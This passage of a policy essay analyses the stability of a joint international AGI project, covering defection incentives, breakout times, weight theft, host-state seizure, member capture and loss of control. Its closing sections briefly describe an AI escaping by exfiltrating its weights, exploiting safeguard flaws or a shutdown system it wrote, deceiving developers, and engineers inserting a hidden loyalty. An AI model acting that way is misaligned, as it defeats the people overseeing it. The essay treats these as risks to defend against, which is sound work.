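Equivalently, *p* must be greater than (*G* − *B*) / (*G* + *P*). The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the terms combine.

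| Situation | *B* | *G* | *P* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States keep separate programmes | 20 | 100 | 50 | 0.53 |
| Pooling makes membership more valuable | 40 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Pooling also makes defection more rewarding | 40 | 150 | 50 | 0.55 |

Pooling doubles the value of membership in this example, because each state gets a better model than it could build alone. That change by itself would allow weaker safeguards, but the laboratory now holds everyone's best work, so stealing from it or seizing it brings a larger gain. Once that gain, *G*, rises above about 143, the joint project needs better safeguards than the separate programmes did. States could therefore value a joint project more than inspection and still find it less stable.

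Members could respond by raising the penalty for defection, *P*. If *P* rose to 150 in the last case, the required chance of stopping a defector would fall to 0.37. That only works if the other members would impose the penalty, which is doubtful when the defector is the United States or China. Reducing the gain from defection, *G*, is more dependable. For example, a state that seizes a data centre gains less if the weights inside are encrypted and it lacks the key.

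*B* includes only what a member still expects to receive. A state that already has the weights of the latest model has less to lose by leaving than one that depends on the project for access. The project would be more stable if it supplied its benefits continuously and could withdraw them. But members would then worry, as Iran did about Eurodif, that the others might cut them off unfairly.

The model also leaves out suspicion. Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that another member will defect successfully, in which case it would lose 100. In the last case, staying is then worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100, or 26, instead of 40. If the value of defecting stays the same, the required *p* rises from 0.55 to 0.62. Members therefore need evidence that the others are complying, as well as the ability to punish defection.

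*p* must be the chance of stopping a defector in time, not of catching it eventually. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that rivals usually cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, so a state that cheats today can expect retaliation later. But with advanced AI, one successful violation might make the violator too powerful to punish. The other members would then have to find the violation, agree on a response and carry it out within the breakout time.

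### How long a secret programme would take

Suppose the joint project trains a model for a year, and one member has hidden chips with 5% of the computing power used in that run. With the same methods, the hidden chips would need 20 years to repeat it. They could repeat it in one year once better methods had made training 20 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the member has to wait:

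*t* = log 20 / log *r* years

That is about 2.7 years if efficiency triples every year, 1.7 years if it improves sixfold, and 1.1 years if it improves sixteenfold. The training run then takes another year.

A cluster of this size would not be very hard to hide. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, so 5% would be 500 to 5,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips would cost roughly $16 million to $156 million.

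The rate of improvement is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Researchers often don't know how much compute developers used, and test scores are a poor measure of ability over long periods. Developers also publish too little about the later stages of training for anyone to measure progress there reliably.

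The low estimates mostly come from narrower definitions of progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. The same researchers' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) implies about 2.2-fold a year for large training runs, according to Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running models that do equally well on a test of difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This figure measures running costs, but the paper finds it close to an earlier estimate for training, which works out at about 2.7-fold.

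High estimates come from tracking the least compute that any developer has needed to reach a given score. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method to get the figure in its title, partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a similar approach and gets a median of about tenfold, but its results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

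| Estimate | Improvement per year | Wait before the one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 6.4 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 3.7 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.7 years |

Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. This is reasonable but towards the slow end, so a safeguard that depends on it could fail a year or more early.

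The faster estimates are probably more relevant to a member of a joint project, because they include the benefits of better data and of learning from other people's models, and a member would have plenty of both. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that its developers trained with the help of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute. If a cheating member could do as well using the joint model's answers, its 5% of the compute would be enough from the first day. But frontier models may be harder to imitate this way, and the project might notice one member asking the joint model millions of questions.

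A small cluster may also benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that switching to the modern type of model improved efficiency 6.3-fold in a very small training run and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. If this pattern holds at larger scales, methods designed for the joint project's huge cluster would help a secret programme less. But the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and its estimates for runs 100,000 times larger are extrapolations.

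The example assumes that the hidden cluster never grows, runs undetected all year, and has access to every improvement in training methods. Secrecy inside the joint project could slow the spread of these improvements, and a halt to research would slow their discovery. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme.

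The secret programme would also only match an old model, because the joint project would normally have a better one by the time the programme finished. The breakout time matters most if the joint project has paused, or if the old model was already dangerous enough to use in an attack on another country.

### Why theft removes the delay

A member that steals the weights can use the model without training anything or waiting for better methods. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take just over two hours. The thief could then run the model on a few chips and, if the model could do AI research, use it to find better training methods without a large cluster.

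If one member stole the model's weights, the others could do little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare a detailed plan for responding to theft of its weights. A plan would save time, but it could not recover them. To stop the thief from using them, governments would have to monitor every cluster large enough to run the model, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring the clusters that can train one.

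Members have to rely mainly on preventing theft of the model weights. They could keep few copies and divide the encryption key so that no country could unlock the stored weights alone. They could also limit how fast data can leave the site. At 10 kilobytes a second, researchers could still send written results, but leaking a terabyte would take more than three years. The speed limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, and a project that served millions of users would need far faster connections.

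These measures would work better against outsiders than against the members' own employees. As with Khan at Urenco, the danger would come from people with legitimate access, such as engineers who have to work on the weights in readable form. Some of their governments might reward them for a copy of the weights.

### Whether a large head start would deter rivals

Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that a joint project might not have to police its rivals. If major powers such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop trying to catch up.

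At present, followers are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Pooling American and European resources would not lengthen this lead much, because the European Union has so little of the world's AI compute. Merging the American companies would lengthen it more, since the American share is split among them.

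To keep a long lead, the project would need far more compute than its rivals. If compute and efficiency keep growing at recent rates, it would need 160 times as much compute as its nearest rival to stay two years ahead. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of 3.2-fold, it would need 1,600 times as much. The United States has about five times as much compute as China.

Cutting off the rival's supply of new chips would make the lead easier to keep. The rival could then advance only by improving its methods, and the necessary advantage would fall to tenfold at the slower rate of progress or a hundredfold at the faster one. But this would require enforcing chip controls, which the head start was supposed to make unnecessary.

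A head start would also deter some rivals more than others. A company may give up if it cannot make the best product, but a government that wants a weapon may be satisfied with one that works, even if another country has a better one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and still considered the effort worthwhile. Emery‑Xu and colleagues say the claim depends on how easily the technology spreads and how much damage a rogue user could do with it.

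A lead could still make the project itself safer. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that the bigger the American lead over China, the less reason the United States has to race. A joint project with a comfortable lead would likewise have less reason to race, and could pause. But in the membership model, a longer lead also raises *G* for anyone who steals the weights.

If AI research began to accelerate by itself, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close. Epoch AI discusses estimates of how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. Some are high enough that AI systems improving AI would make progress faster and faster, and others are not. If the true figure is too low for that, followers would probably continue to catch up. Members should not rely on a head start while the true figure is unknown.

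### Seizure by the host state

An international body's guards could not stop the army of a large host state. Forethought would put half of the allied project's chips outside the United States, much as the 1946 plan would have spread out the atomic plants. It would also give all nine founders access to shutdown switches.

Keeping half of the chips abroad would not delay the United States for long. If it seized the other half, it would need methods twice as efficient to repeat the project's last training run in the same time. Developing them would take less than eight months if efficiency triples every year and less than four if it improves tenfold. If ten countries each had a tenth of the chips, a host that seized its share would wait about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

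Spreading the chips so widely would make the weights easier to steal, because each site that uses them is another place to copy them. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of a leak every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with one site and 87% with ten.

The project could avoid this trade-off if each site trained only part of the model, so that no host had all the weights. At present this would be slow, because large training runs need fast connections. Better methods of distributed training would solve the problem, but they would also help a cheating state combine many small, hidden clusters. Barnett lists these methods among the developments that could make AI impossible to restrain.

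The shutdown switches are more promising than dispersal alone, but if a data centre runs until it receives a signal to stop, the host can keep it running by cutting the cable. It would be better if the chips needed fresh permission every few days and stopped without it. A government that had seized the chips could try to remove this lock, so the other governments would have to respond before it succeeded.

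The members would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the work. If one founder could stop it alone, that founder could threaten a shutdown to get its way in an unrelated dispute. If six of the nine had to agree, a host could keep the machines running by winning over three others. A reasonable compromise would let any two members stop a run for a few days and require a majority to extend the halt. False alarms would then do little harm, as long as no rival was close enough to benefit from them.

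The members outside the host state could also refuse to replace the chips. If a host seized half of them and the other members kept expanding fourfold a year, the others would have 16 times as much compute as the host after two years. This should discourage a host that imports its chips. It would discourage the United States less, because American companies design most advanced chips, although the country would still need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them.

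A host government planning to seize the site would presumably copy the weights first, and neither a switch nor a lack of new chips would affect those copies. Protection against seizure therefore depends heavily on protection against theft.

### Capture by one member

A member could also take control of the project without seizing anything. It could fill important posts with people loyal to it, put pressure on the company doing the work, or have its engineers train the model to secretly favour its interests. Requiring special majorities offers limited protection, because whoever controls the laboratory also controls what the other members know when they vote.

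Small members would be especially dependent on others for information. Forethought would give a seat on the project's board only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. The eight American allies would share 15%, so a small one such as New Zealand might have access to a shutdown switch but lack a seat on the board, where it would learn whether to use the switch.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends internal auditors in addition to ordinary government oversight. It also recommends that a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development, so that the people managing the risks don't judge their own work. The project would prepare for an internal power grab as it would for theft or a military threat. In an international project, different members should choose the auditors, so that a state trying to hide something would have to deceive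 or recruit people from several countries.

More auditors would mean more people who could steal the model. The project could reduce this risk by giving auditors the records of each training run and letting them question the model without access to its weights. They could look for signs that it favoured one country. They might miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances, so engineers from several countries should also work on the training itself, which would make it harder for one group to insert such behaviour unnoticed.

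### Changes in the balance of power

International institutions usually reflect the balance of power when states create them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that this makes them easier to set up, but that members increasingly challenge the rules as power shifts. An AI project could itself cause such shifts, because its members would not benefit equally from the same model. A country with many factories and robots might gain much more than one whose economy depended on office work.

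Both rising and declining members could then become dissatisfied. A rising member would want more votes than the treaty gave it, and might expect to do better alone. A declining member would expect worse terms at the next negotiation, and might decide to take what it could while its position was still strong. In the membership model, *B* would fall for both even if the project was working well.

Forethought's temporary treaty is meant to keep the first terms from lasting forever, but the draft sets a deadline for new terms with no fallback if members miss it. If the talks failed, the United States would still have half of the project's chips on its territory. A member that would benefit from a breakdown has little reason to compromise, so the treaty should keep the existing voting rules, switches and shared keys in force until members agree on new ones.

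Members could also agree on a formula that adjusted their voting shares automatically. Intelsat did this by linking votes to use of its satellites. Basing votes on the compute each member owned would be a mistake, because it would reward members for building capacity outside the project. Contributions to the project would be a better basis, perhaps with a maximum for any one country.

Such a formula would be easiest to agree on early. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that a state unsure whether it will win a race is more willing to accept rules that protect the losers. Once the United States or China is confident of winning, it will see only disadvantages in the same rules.

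### Loss of control of the AI itself

A project could keep all its members and still lose control of its AI. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, but they cannot set its goals directly or reliably tell what those goals are. For that reason, Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a way to build superintelligence now. However, they suggest a globally monitored AI project as one of the conditions for eventually lifting the ban they propose. They disagree with advocates of joint operation more about when to start such a project than about whether to have one.

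Joint ownership would make it easier to pause dangerous work for months, since no member would fall behind another, but it could make it harder to stop work within minutes. OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to halt a training run by hand in September 2026, and consulting nine governments would take longer. Staff at each site should therefore be able to stop a run immediately without asking anyone, but should need the members' approval to restart it.

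The safeguards against theft would help here too, because a model would need to copy its weights out of the building to escape. But a capable model might find flaws in those safeguards that a human thief would miss. Developers already use AI to write much of their code, and a shutdown system would offer little protection if the model it is supposed to stop had written or maintained it. The switches would have to be simple enough for people to build and check themselves.

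Members might also disagree about whether a model was dangerous. Suppose a test gives ambiguous evidence that a model is deceiving its developers. A member that expects large profits or military benefits may want to continue, while one that expects less may want to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists the discovery of an unacceptable risk among the crises to plan for. If members agree in advance which results would end a run, they will have less room to argue when the results arrive.

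The member governments would need to make that decision before the run produced a finished model. Afterwards, each would have to trust that no other had kept a copy, and a member that no longer trusted the others would have a strong reason to keep one itself.
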